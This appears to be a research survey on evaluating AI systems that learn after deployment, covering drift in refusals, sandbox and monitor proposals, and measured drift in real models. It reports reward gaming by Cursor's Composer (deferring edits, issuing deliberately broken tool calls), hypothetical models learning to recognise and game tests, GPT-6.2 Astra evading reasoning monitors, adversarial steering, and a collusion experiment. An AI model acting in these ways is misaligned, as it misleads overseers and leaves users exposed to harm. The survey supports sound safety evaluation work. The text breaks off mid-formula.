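# Evaluating AI systems that change after deployment: sandboxes before release and monitors that forecast behaviour

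## How an AI system can change after it is released

Continual learning is any automatic process by which an AI system's experience in use changes its later behaviour. Most developers of large AI models train a model, freeze it, test it and then release it, so people use the same version that passed the tests. Memory features, notes that a system writes for itself and updates from user feedback can all make the system in use behave differently from the one tested. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a position paper of May 2026, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues propose that evaluators judge such systems by how their behaviour changes over time. They suggest using a sandbox in which a system develops under observation before release, and a monitor that forecasts how a deployed system's behaviour will change. Both are still proposals, with partial precedents.

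Fazl Barez, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), illustrates change after release with a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. On the day of its release, a user asks for a piece of malware, and CodeBot refuses and explains why. Its weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets, then keep updating as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users push back on refusals by saying, often truthfully, that they test security for a living. Because the updates favour satisfied users, CodeBot learns that pushback usually comes from someone with a good reason. By month six it is more likely to comply with the same request in the same words, although nobody attacked it and no engineer decided on the change.

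Weight updates can make an assistant answer the same question differently the second time, but its answer can also change while its weights stay as they were at release. The user might have mentioned a job in security twenty messages earlier in the same conversation, or the assistant might have saved a note about that job in spring and looked it up in autumn.

### Three kinds of adaptation

Pacchiardi and colleagues use "model" to mean the computation that turns inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models together with the interface and the configuration that connects them. The product CodeBot is a system, and it can change while the neural network inside it, which is a model, stays the same. A turn is one input and the reply to it. The context window is the text that a model can take in at once, and a session is the series of turns that share one context window. A snapshot is the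 fixed version of a system that evaluators test at release.

In-context adaptation lasts for one session. Earlier turns stay in the model's context window and influence later replies, but a new session starts without them. Every ordinary chat assistant adapts in this way, and it can draw on a lot of text. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that several models have windows of one to two million tokens (fragments of words). Two million tokens is about 25 novels.

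Storage-based adaptation uses an external store that outlasts the session. The memory features of ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Transformer describes Claude's as a separate database that the model consults much as it would an attached file. Pacchiardi and colleagues also list agent skills, which are files of instructions that an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools as well as answering) loads when a task needs them. Skills count as adaptation only if the files change as a result of use, as when an agent revises its own instructions after a failed job. The French article *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta* reported that Cursor, a company known for its AI code editor, launched a workspace in autumn 2026 that keeps context over months of work and shares it among many agents.

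Parameter-based adaptation changes the system's parameters. These are usually the model's weights, but Pacchiardi and colleagues include the way a system's components connect, so an agent that rewrites its own architecture also counts as parameter-based adaptation.

### Which products update their weights from use

As far as their makers have disclosed, the weights of the large general-purpose assistants do not change as people use them. The publication Transformer reported in January 2026 that a frontier model's weights stay fixed once it is in service, and that praising a model in a chat does not change them. The documented exceptions are narrower products, of which Cursor's is the best described.

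Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it on users' responses by reinforcement learning, a method that shifts a model towards actions that earned a higher numerical reward. Suppose the developers want a suggestion to appear only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They can assign 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion earns on average

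0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p is above 0.25. A model that maximises this reward will stay silent when acceptance is unlikely. The production reward is more complicated, since it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

The calculation for adjusting the model's weights is valid only for data from the current version, so Cursor must release each new version to users before it can compute the next update. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours, on a product that handled over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

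By March 2026 Cursor was applying a similar loop to Composer, a model that writes and edits code at greater length. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, tests for regressions, and deploys the new version if the results are good. According to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026 and relaunched the editor as Grok Build on 30 November, with much of the software rewritten. The loop used in March may therefore not match the current one.

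AI systems were updating their weights after release before there were language-model products. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a system that learned from the outcomes of the matches it made between drivers and riders. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) credits the system with over $30 million in extra yearly revenue. The paper cites Lyft's system and Cursor Tab as evidence that systems that get a usable reward signal after release should keep learning. These performance gains explain why companies will keep building such systems, whatever evaluators would prefer.

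Research on general models is also moving toward systems that update their own weights after release. Google's Titans design, which the publication Transformer covers, runs a small memory module beside a frozen core model, and the module updates its own weights when it receives surprising input. On 27 October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a "sleep" method. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model holds new information in fast short-term components while in use. It then goes offline on a schedule, moves that information into long-term weights and rehearses on examples it generates itself. The method is a research result and not a shipped product.

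Some headlines about models that change themselves do not describe cumulative change through use. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November experiment in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them and raised its accuracy on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The changes did not accumulate, because each session began again from the original weights, and the material was a pool of graded practice problems rather than data from users.

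### The state, in symbols

One notation covers all these cases. Pacchiardi and colleagues write z(s,t) for the system's state after turn t of session s, meaning everything inside the system that carries past experience forward. When an input x arrives, the system draws its output y from a probability distribution over everything it could produce:

y ~ p(· | z(s,t), x).

The environment, which includes users, software tools and other AI systems, returns some feedback r. That may be a written correction, or just the fact that the user kept the suggested code. An update rule, here called U, then gives the next state:

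z(s,t+1) = U(z(s,t), x, y, r).

We can split the system's state into the context, the external store and the parameters, written z = (c, m, θ). In-context adaptation alone changes only c, which grows from turn to turn and returns to its starting value when the session ends. Storage-based adaptation changes m, which carries over into the next session. Parameter-based adaptation changes θ. Real products combine these types of adaptation. For example, a chat assistant with memory changes both c and m.

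In a frozen system, z never changes, so z(s,t) = z(0,0) for every session and turn, and the distribution of outputs depends only on x. The system samples from that distribution, so it can give different replies to the same question without having changed. To show that CodeBot has changed, an evaluator would have to ask it the same question many times on day one and many times in month six, then compare the refusal rates.

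By this definition, hardly any chat product is frozen, even if its weights never change. Much writing on the subject, including Transformer's article, uses "frozen" to describe only the weights, and a reader who misses the difference will think that today's assistants change less than they do.

### Whether memory counts as learning

Barez, by contrast, uses "continual learning" only for changes to a model's weights, which excludes chat memory and document retrieval. He first describes it more broadly, as a model updating its behaviour when it meets new observations, and memory would seem to fit that description. He narrows the term because an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

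Pacchiardi and colleagues count memory because it has the effect that concerns them. A deployed system with memory responds differently as it accumulates experience, and two users' copies diverge. Barez co-authored their paper, and Pacchiardi commented on a draft of Barez's essay, so they seem to differ over the use of a word and disagree little about the facts.

The broad usage seems better for testing, because someone who wants to know whether CodeBot will still refuse in month six has to allow for saved notes as much as for changed weights. The point about repair still holds, but it does not exactly match the division between memory and weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes four places where experience can persist. Three correspond to the context, the external store and the parameters. The fourth is activations, the internal numerical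 states that a model computes while it reads, which a system can save and reuse. Saving activations does not change the weights, so they count as memory under Barez's test, but people can hardly inspect them or edit a single fact in them.

Deleting an entry from an ordinary text store can also leave more behind than Barez's contrast implies. Agents summarise and merge their notes, which the survey warns may overwrite earlier records. If an operator removes the offending entry, its influence may remain in a later summary.

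The survey adds its own requirement that memory should count as learning only if it improves what the agent does next, not just what it can recall. This is a sensible standard for someone building a useful agent, but it is too narrow for someone checking a system's safety, who cares at least as much about changes for the worse.

### Automatic change, new releases and fine-tuning

AI products have always changed between versions. A developer gathers feedback, then trains, tests and releases a new version. A customer may also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count either as continual learning because each is a one-off change that somebody makes deliberately, at a known time, and can test before anyone relies on it.

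Cursor's loop is close to this border. The weights stay fixed between updates, and Cursor tests each new version of Composer before releasing it, much like a conventional release. But the training signal comes directly from use, and the cycle can repeat several times a day. Behdin and colleagues treat Cursor Tab as a continual learner, and it meets the definition at the start of this section. The border is a matter of degree. As the interval between updates shrinks from months to hours, there is less time for each test and less human judgement in each change.

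The start-up Trajectory raises the same difficulty. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory's customers take an openly available model, connect the start-up's platform to their working applications and let the platform retrain the model automatically on data about how well the model performed. The founders insist that people keep control of the training. Which side of the border a customer falls on would depend on how much of that control consists of reviewing each new version.

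### Private and shared change

Interactions with one user can change the system for that user alone, for an organisation, or for everyone. In-context adaptation normally affects only the current session. Changes to stored data or parameters can be kept private or shared between users.

| Kind of adaptation | Private to one user or organisation | Shared more widely |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | A single chat | Not usual |
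| Storage-based | A chat assistant's memory of its user | A project store that many agents read |
| Parameter-based | A customer's own model, retrained on its usage data | Cursor Tab, Composer and Lyft's driver matching |

Shared and private change give an evaluator different problems. Under shared change there is a single line of versions, and Cursor can test each one before releasing it, but whatever the model learns from some users reaches all the others. Private change keeps one user's influence away from others but creates many more versions to test. A product with a million users and a memory feature has a million states, all descended from one snapshot. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would move it part of the way towards private change.

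### From states to behavioural profiles

A complete record of z would be of little use to an evaluator. It may contain billions of weights and a long text history, most of its dimensions do not correspond to any recognisable behaviour, and the states of differently built systems cannot be compared on a common scale. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore use a much shorter description, the behavioural profile b(s,t). It covers capabilities, which are what the system can do (such as planning many steps ahead or assisting with chemical synthesis), and propensities, which are what it tends to do under given conditions (such as refusing certain requests or answering honestly).

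The idea of profiling an AI system comes from personality psychology. Psychologists predict how people will behave from traits, which are relatively stable differences between people that show up across many tasks, rather than from a genome and a full record of each person's past. Similarly, an AI system's profile is a modest number of scores that should help predict its behaviour in situations nobody has tested.

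The analogy is limited because psychologists look for traits that persist, whereas an AI system's profile is tracked because it may change. There is also less agreement on which dimensions to use for AI systems, and Pacchiardi and colleagues leave that choice open. No profile can predict behaviour fully, partly because the things being scored are imperfectly defined and partly because of randomness in the outputs, which better definitions would not remove.

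A short list of scores leaves out two further things that affect behaviour. One is particular facts in the system's state, such as a customer's billing record or a password-like key it has memorised. The other is the tools and permissions the deployment gives it. For example, an assistant can become more dangerous when someone connects it to a bank account, even if its profile is unchanged.

The profile compresses the state, so different states can have the same profile. Two copies of CodeBot might refuse the same share of harmful requests today but behave differently next month, because one has a saved note that has not yet affected its behaviour. Forecasting later behaviour therefore requires the state as well as the current scores.

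A system's trajectory is the path its profile takes over turns and sessions. Research on AI agents often uses "trajectory" to mean the log of what an agent did during a task, such as opening a file, running a test or editing a line. Here, that log is called an action sequence. An agent can take five hundred actions in an afternoon without any change in its capabilities or propensities, while a short exchange that leaves a lasting note in memory can change them.

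How a system changes after release depends on the inputs it receives, which its own behaviour partly determines. Users react to its answers, and an agent's choice of tool affects which result it reads next. In Lyft's matching system, each match moves a driver across the city, which changes the matches available afterwards. Two copies that begin with a small difference in behaviour may therefore receive different inputs and learn different things from them.

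### Benign drift and adversarial steering

Unwanted change has two sources, benign drift and adversarial steering. Benign drift comes from ordinary use. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that learns from many empathetic conversations and gets worse at reasoning about patients' privacy, and a coding assistant that becomes fluent in attack techniques after months of helping an honest security researcher. Adversarial steering is deliberate. In their example, an attacker asks a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions, each chosen to move the system a little further from refusing dangerous ones. They say the system could also steer itself by shaping its own learning towards some end.

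"Benign" describes the users' intentions and not the result, which can be just as bad. CodeBot's weakening refusals are benign drift in this sense.

Composer, a working product, is a milder case. It was rewarded partly for the edits it made and was not penalized for code it had not written. Over successive updates, it began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without a correction; the company noticed the shift through monitoring and changed the reward. Earlier, the developers had been discarding failed tool calls from the training data, so those calls could never receive a negative reward. Composer then learned to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

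In both episodes, Composer's propensities probably changed while its ability to write code did not. The users who supplied the training signal were only trying to get their work done. The pressure to change came from a gap between what the reward measured and what the developers wanted. An attacker who understood such a gap could exploit it, and the resulting profile might look the same as one that had developed without an attack.

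## Why a test of the released version stops describing the system in use

When evaluators tested CodeBot before its release, it refused to write malware, gave only limited help with known vulnerabilities and wrote secure code by default. Barez uses the example to argue that results like these expire as the assistant learns from its users. Pacchiardi and colleagues make the same case for continual learning in general. The argument has five premises:

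1. A release test describes one fixed version of a system.
2. Its results apply to what people use only if the system behaves the same over time and across users.
3. Learning in use makes behaviour differ over time and across users.
4. Those differences can make the system less safe or less useful.
5. Nobody can repeat the tests after every change.

Together, these claims imply that evaluators need something besides the release test. This conclusion depends heavily on the claim that constant re-testing is infeasible, because otherwise evaluators could run the same tests more often. That claim also depends more than the others on how the product is designed.

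### What release tests cover

In Barez's outline, a government safety institute receives a model from its developer, tests it and writes a report, and the developer then releases the model. The report describes what people will use because the tested and released models are the same.

In practice, developers test more than one version. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that release testing includes fine-tuned versions and versions without safety training. But each of these versions is fixed, so a release test still describes only a few snapshots of the system.

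Some tests follow a system as it adapts within a conversation. The newspaper Business Standard reports that Anthropic, in a paper of 13 November 2026, criticises single-prompt tests and recommends having a second AI model play the user. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point in the simulated conversation. This is a reasonable way to test in-context adaptation, at least for conversations of the simulated length. But if every conversation starts from the same snapshot, the results don't reflect what an assistant's memory will contain after six months.

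### Whether people use the tested version

An evaluator only needs the system's behaviour on what was tested to stay close to the test results. If CodeBot refused 99% of malware requests in the test and 98.8% in use, the report would still be a fair guide. Even this closeness is hard to establish from outside, including for models that never learn from their users.

A test of the released version can stop describing the system in use because a provider can change the model's standing instructions, the filters around it or the model behind a product name without announcing it. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 providers published enough for an outsider to fully connect a safety evaluation to the system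 in service. The documents did not consistently identify the evaluated version, show which version was answering, or explain when a change in behaviour would lead to a new evaluation.

The audit also included four small experiments, which found that behaviour varied between services offering the same model, DeepSeek V3, between languages within one deployment, and over 30 days of repeated queries. The experiments could not establish what caused the variation, because no outsider could match the systems to an evaluated version.

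*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) similarly found that none of nine developers gave outsiders a way to trace a reply back to the evaluation of the version that produced it. Seven of the nine published quantitative safety results, so the developers were not neglecting tests. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The host can matter too, since Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own service does not apply to the same models. One person did the scoring, although a co-author then checked the evidence.

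The LessWrong post *the name is not the model* describes a model that, when called through one serving route, justified about one refusal in ten by citing a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in its logged instructions. It never did so through another route. The caller could not tell whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden layer of the serving system had added it.

Tested and deployed systems therefore already failed to match reliably before continual learning, but continual learning creates a different problem. When a provider makes a silent update, it can test the new version first, but outsiders aren't told about the change. Hashes, short codes computed from a deployment's contents, can help with this. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash, which lets an evaluator check that two versions are identical. CodeBot's hash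 would change with every update to its weights, so an evaluator could tell that the tested version had been replaced, but not whether the new one still refuses to write malware.

### What CodeBot could learn

Developers normally apply safety training and run tests near the end of development, so little happens afterwards to undo the training or make the test results out of date. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that safety work loses this "last-mover advantage" when a system learns in use, because that learning comes later.

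People disagree about how soon this will affect the weights of leading models. Barez thought in January 2026 that continual learning at that scale was still far off, whereas *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests it may be closer than people commonly assume. Memory features make assistants diverge whichever view is right.

Barez imagines three changes in CodeBot over six months. The first is capability drift, in which conversations with security researchers make it better at exploiting vulnerabilities, so the finding of "limited capability" no longer holds. Mint's opinion piece *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* extends the idea to a law firm's model that becomes expert in loopholes and a hospital's model that learns which treatments could kill undetected.

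CodeBot's refusals also weaken over time. Barez points out that later learning changes the same weights that store the safety training, and nothing prevents it from overwriting that training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also warns that a model could lose its safety training by accident or because an attacker plants harmful training data.

Finally, CodeBot might learn to recognise tests. It could start to treat formal wording and systematic questioning as signs of an evaluation, and behave more cautiously than it does with ordinary users. This would be worse for evaluators than the other two changes, because even a new test would be misleading.

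Research on released models gives this last possibility mixed support. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in production. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what Barez imagines. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the evaluation was for moved the score substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

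A later version of a model may react differently to signs that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a coding task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results, which come from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, very tentative. OpenAI also reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra (quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi). In these cases the change came from the developer's training, and whether ordinary use could produce it is a guess.

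It seems safe to assume that changes after release *can* matter, though experiments are needed to show how often they do. Behdin and colleagues object that freezing a system is no safer, because the world around it changes and it then either degrades or needs people to intervene, which has its own risks. Learning might also help a system adapt to new safety rules without retraining from scratch. This is a good argument against banning continual learning, but it does not show that an old test result still describes the updated system. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which deals with models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, points out that successful adaptation is not evidence that a system is still safe after an update.

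### The cost of testing again

Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, asks how many models there will be, how often they will update and how large the updates will be. The first two answers determine the cost of constant testing. If there are N separately adapting models, each updates u times a day and each test has k items, the number of test runs per day is

N × u × k.

The table uses a test of 1,000 items, which is small for a general-purpose assistant. The last two cases are scenarios from Chan's talk. She gives no update rate for personal assistants, so the table's rate of one a day is an assumption.

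| Case | Separate models | Updates per day | Test runs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model, updated daily | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| One shared model, updated every five hours | 1 | about 5 | about 5,000 |
| A million private assistants | 1 million | 1 | 1 billion |
| A model for each Fortune 500 company, updated every minute | 500 | 1,440 | 720 million |
| A personal assistant for half the world's adults | about 3 billion | 1 | about 3 trillion |

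A large company could perhaps pay for a billion short test runs, but the cost per user would still be unreasonable. If each user's assistant adapted privately and needed 1,000 test runs a day, someone who sent it 20 requests a day would need 50 test runs for every real request, and having fewer customers would not improve that ratio. If a million such users shared one model, the 1,000 test runs would amount to 0.005% of the traffic. The premise that nobody can re-test after every change is therefore strong for private adaptation but weak for shared adaptation.

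Chan's question about the size of updates suggests a partial solution, since an operator might skip tests after small ones. But a one-line note in memory barely changes the system's state and may still change its behaviour a lot. An operator would need a measure of change that reliably shows when a new test is needed.

Random sampling is another way to save money, and it is useful for detecting drift across a population. If 3,000 randomly chosen assistants all pass a reliable test, the operator can be 95% confident that no more than about one in 1,000 of the whole population would fail. That takes three million runs instead of a billion. But in a population of a million, about 1,000 assistants could still fail, and the operator wouldn't know which ones. If an attacker has steered one particular assistant, the sample has only a 0.3% chance of including it, so sampling gives an individual user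 almost no protection.

### What re-testing a shared model can miss

The tests are affordable when everyone uses the same model and the developer holds back each update until it passes. Cursor does roughly this with Composer. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems, recommends testing each update on a permanent set of cases and on a fresh set that differs from it. It also defines a simple measure of drift between consecutive versions:

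D(t, t+1) = the probability that versions t and t+1 choose different outcomes for the same request,

where an outcome is a category such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. A positive value is not a failure, since the new choice may be better, but it shows which requests need inspection. The measure cannot detect an answer that has become worse while remaining an answer.

Small differences can also add up. If each of 100 updates changes the outcome for 0.5% of requests, the last version could differ from the first on up to 50% of them, although no single update looked alarming. The developer should compare each new version with the released version as well as the previous one. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that updates that pass separately may not be safe together, especially when memories, weights, tools and permissions all change.

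Worse, the tests may be bad at distinguishing good updates from harmful ones. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) studied agents that store lessons from past tasks and revise them. When an agent accepted a revision, the check made at that point agreed with the agent's later results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. Stricter acceptance criteria reduced regressions but did not make the checks more accurate. They can also leave an agent following an obsolete rule after its environment has changed.

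Frequent testing may make a test less reliable. Barez and Chan both warn that a system that learns from everything it encounters may learn from its evaluations and become good at passing them rather than safe. Testing a copy with learning switched off, then discarding it, prevents the system from learning directly from the test. But a developer who keeps choosing the updates with the best scores is still fitting the system to the test. For this reason, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls for an evaluation that is independent of the scores used to select an update and covers the whole configuration that will go into service, including memory and tool rules.

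Infrequent testing can miss temporary drops in performance, as researchers found in much smaller systems. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) trained image-recognition networks on one task after another. The networks rehearsed stored examples from earlier tasks to avoid forgetting them. Researchers usually tested this method only at the end of each task, and it looked fairly stable. When De Lange and colleagues tested after every training step, they saw accuracy on earlier tasks collapse at the start of a new one, then partly recover. They named this the stability gap.

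On a benchmark with 100 kinds of image split into 20 tasks, average accuracy at the end of training was 32.9%. The lowest accuracy on each earlier task during training averaged 0.5% when the researchers tested at every step and 3.6% when they tested at every thousandth step. These figures are not strictly comparable because the final average also includes the newest task, but the end-of-task tests did not show how low accuracy fell during training.

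These were small networks facing abrupt changes of task, and the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. Still, the result shows an advantage of training a separate copy and releasing only the finished version, because users never encounter the temporary collapse. They could encounter it in a system that learns while serving them, and De Lange and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls the incoming data might deliberately cause one.

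### Whether filters are enough

Defenders of current practice can reply that the release test is not the only protection. Filters check a system's inputs and outputs, and reasoning monitors check its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. If these catch harmful behaviour, it may not matter what the system has learned.

Filters can still stop some harms after a system changes. A filter that recognises malware can block it six months after release, whether or not CodeBot would have refused to write it. Pacchiardi and colleagues want to keep filters for content such as toxic language, which can be recognised without knowing the system's history.

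Developers tune filters and monitors on the released version. They collect examples of its good and bad behaviour, choose a threshold that catches most of the bad without blocking too much of the good, and measure the error rates. Those rates apply only to that version's outputs. Once the system learns to produce different outputs, the threshold stays the same but the error rates are no longer known. The examples used for tuning also lack any behaviour that the release tests never elicited, so the filter tends to miss the same behaviour as the tests.

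Suppose that at release CodeBot complies with 1% of harmful requests and the filter misses 5% of the resulting answers, so harmful answers reach users for 0.05% of harmful requests. Suppose that six months later CodeBot complies with 30%. It has also started presenting exploit code as a routine security exercise, which the filter's developers never saw, and the filter now misses 40% of harmful answers. Harmful answers then reach users for 12% of harmful requests. A calculation that treated the filter as independent of CodeBot's changes would still use the 5% miss rate and give 1.5%, one eighth of the actual figure.

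Reasoning monitors have the same weakness. A monitor tuned on the released version may raise false alarms about requests the system has since learned to handle well, and miss new kinds of bad reasoning. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's newsletter, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Although this was a change between two releases, it shows that a monitor that is accurate on one version may not be accurate on the next.

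Developers can update the filters too. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform that runs several fixed versions of a filter side by side, so that engineers can release changes while specialists check the new detectors for regressions. It calls the usual quality checks lengthy and expensive. Those checks are manageable when one filter guards one shared model, but they get harder when a million assistants are developing different behaviours behind the same filter. Chan lists classifiers that run during deployment among the methods that might still work, and notes that some read a model's internal activity at a fraction of the usual cost. She considers them probably insufficient on their own, and nobody had yet applied them to continual learning.

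### Whether tests already cover the worst case

Another defence relies on the modified versions that developers test before release. If a model cannot help build a weapon even after experts have removed its safeguards and fine-tuned it for that purpose, friendly pressure that weakens its refusals will not make it able to. Developers use this reasoning. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic reports some dangerous capabilities as the highest score among several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards.

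This argument is a strong answer to the problem of eroding refusals, provided the test finds too little capability to worry about. Some leading models no longer meet that condition. OpenAI has classed GPT-6.2 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. When the worst-case test finds dangerous capability in a model like that, safety depends on refusals, filters and access controls, and a release test cannot guarantee that the refusals will last.

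The defence is also weaker against capability drift, because the evaluators' fine-tuning only approximates what a system might learn later. Mint describes a 2025 experiment at MIT in which a model with one billion weights trained itself on notes it had written. Its score on a set of test puzzles rose from zero to over 70%. Puzzles are a narrow task, and a frontier developer would probably elicit more from its model before release than the first score suggests. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a capability ceiling measured on one day will hold after months of learning. Separately, Pacchiardi and colleagues criticise these tests for ignoring information about how people will use the system. From such a test, CodeBot's operator could learn that a dangerous version exists, but not whether a year of ordinary programming is likely to produce it.

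### Whether methods from online learning carry over

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI needs new evaluation methods because a general-purpose assistant has no complete list of tasks to test. Researchers have studied systems that learn from a stream of data for decades, but traditionally these systems learn clearly defined tasks. Researchers can then test a system on every task after each step, as De Lange and colleagues did. This would suit Lyft's driver matching, which has one job and measurable results.

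Statistical methods may work better than exhaustive tests for systems that change after release. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose auditing a deployed system by continuously monitoring whether it breaks a stated constraint, with an explicit estimate of the uncertainty. Such an audit could use ordinary traffic and would not require a full set of tests after every update.

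This kind of monitoring requires a constraint that someone can measure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found it unfair to Black defendants because it wrongly flagged them as likely to reoffend more often than it did other defendants. The developer defended it using another definition of fairness, and better monitoring could not have settled which definition to use. Safety is less well specified than fairness. To monitor CodeBot's refusals in this way, someone would first have to decide how often it may help a stranger who claims to be a security tester, and how to tell from the traffic when it has helped too often.

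## What has been measured about behaviour that drifts with use

CodeBot is invented, but researchers have measured similar changes in real models. They typically test a model, then let it hold a long conversation, collect memories or train itself, and test it again. Safety usually got worse, sometimes by a lot, though a few systems stayed the same or improved. None of the experiments shows how often products drift in ordinary use.

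### Drift within a conversation

Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from the personality or role that its developer gave it. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a 2024 study found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B chatted with itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later studies in which models followed their instructions less well as conversations grew longer. One suggested cause is that the standing instructions become a small part of a long text and influence the reply less.

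How far a model drifts also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a direction in the internal activity of the model Qwen 3 32B that separates its usual assistant persona from other personas. GPT-5 played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject. Qwen moved far from the assistant end in therapy conversations and in philosophical ones about AI self-awareness, but only slightly in coding and writing, and nobody was trying to break its safeguards. A shift in internal activity is not in itself harmful behaviour.

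Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, did find a shift in behaviour during coding sessions. They collected 57 real working sessions from users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. At chosen points they copied the session's context, used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy. A second AI model scored the answer from 0 to 3. An answer scored 3 if it disclaimed having preferences, as these models usually do in a fresh chat, and 0 if it simply chose Python. As a control, the researchers asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

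One study ran 23 models on one long session. For 17 of them, the average score was at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler. Across all the models, the drop ranged from −0.15 (a higher score after the real session) to 0.83. The drop didn't grow steadily, and was often there at the earliest point measured. Compaction, in which the agent summarises earlier context to free up space, did not reliably remove it. A single short exchange that restated the expected manner restored that manner in nearly all the models tested.

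This shift looks more like a quick response to having real work in the context than a slow accumulation of experience. Text from an unrelated session shifted the answers by a similar amount. Most people would also not consider a change in a model's favourite programming language a safety problem. In practical terms, some models wrote much longer answers and ignored formatting instructions, but the same contexts made tool calls more accurate when a model continued the original task, probably because it still had the relevant information. *The Assistant Axis* and *ContextEcho* may therefore disagree about coding only because one measured internal activity during short conversations and the other measured answers to off-topic questions after long ones.

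*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that the share of safe replies fell as a user kept pursuing the same harmful goal, sometimes even when the user's messages did not become more aggressive. Because these conversations were adversarial, the result does not show whether safety also declines in ordinary use.

### Rewards recorded in the prompt

A model can also pick up a bad habit from a record of what earned rewards. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, added an agent's past choices and rewards to its prompt and gave it maths problems. The agent could use a coding tool, at a cost of 0.7, or reason without it, at a cost of 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Since the tool costs 0.5 more, it is worth using only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than

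0.5 / 1.2 ≈ 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or
0.5 / 5.0 = 10 percentage points on a hard one.

An agent is usually right to skip the tool on easy problems. The researchers wanted to know whether practice on easy problems would make it skip the tool on hard ones too.

Over five rounds, the share of hard problems on which the small model Qwen3-4B used the tool fell from 45.2% to 24.8%. The share fell further for two versions that the researchers had trained to use the tool more, from 59.2% to 28.7% and from 57.3% to 17.2%. Those versions started out more accurate than the original model on hard problems but ended up slightly less accurate. GPT-4.1-mini's share fell less, from 58.6% to 47.1%.

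The figures suggest a more gradual change than the tipping process Han and colleagues describe, in which behaviour flips from following its training to following rewards. In the version that fell furthest, tool use dropped in every round, with the largest drop in the first. Skipping a useful tool is also a failure of strategy rather than of safety.

Their second experiment comes closer to a safety problem. Eight copies of Qwen3-8B each decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders' capital grew by 20%, and if too few did, it shrank by 20%. Copies that stayed out kept what they had. If p is the chance that enough others join in, colluding pays on average when

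1.2p + 0.8(1 − p) > 1,

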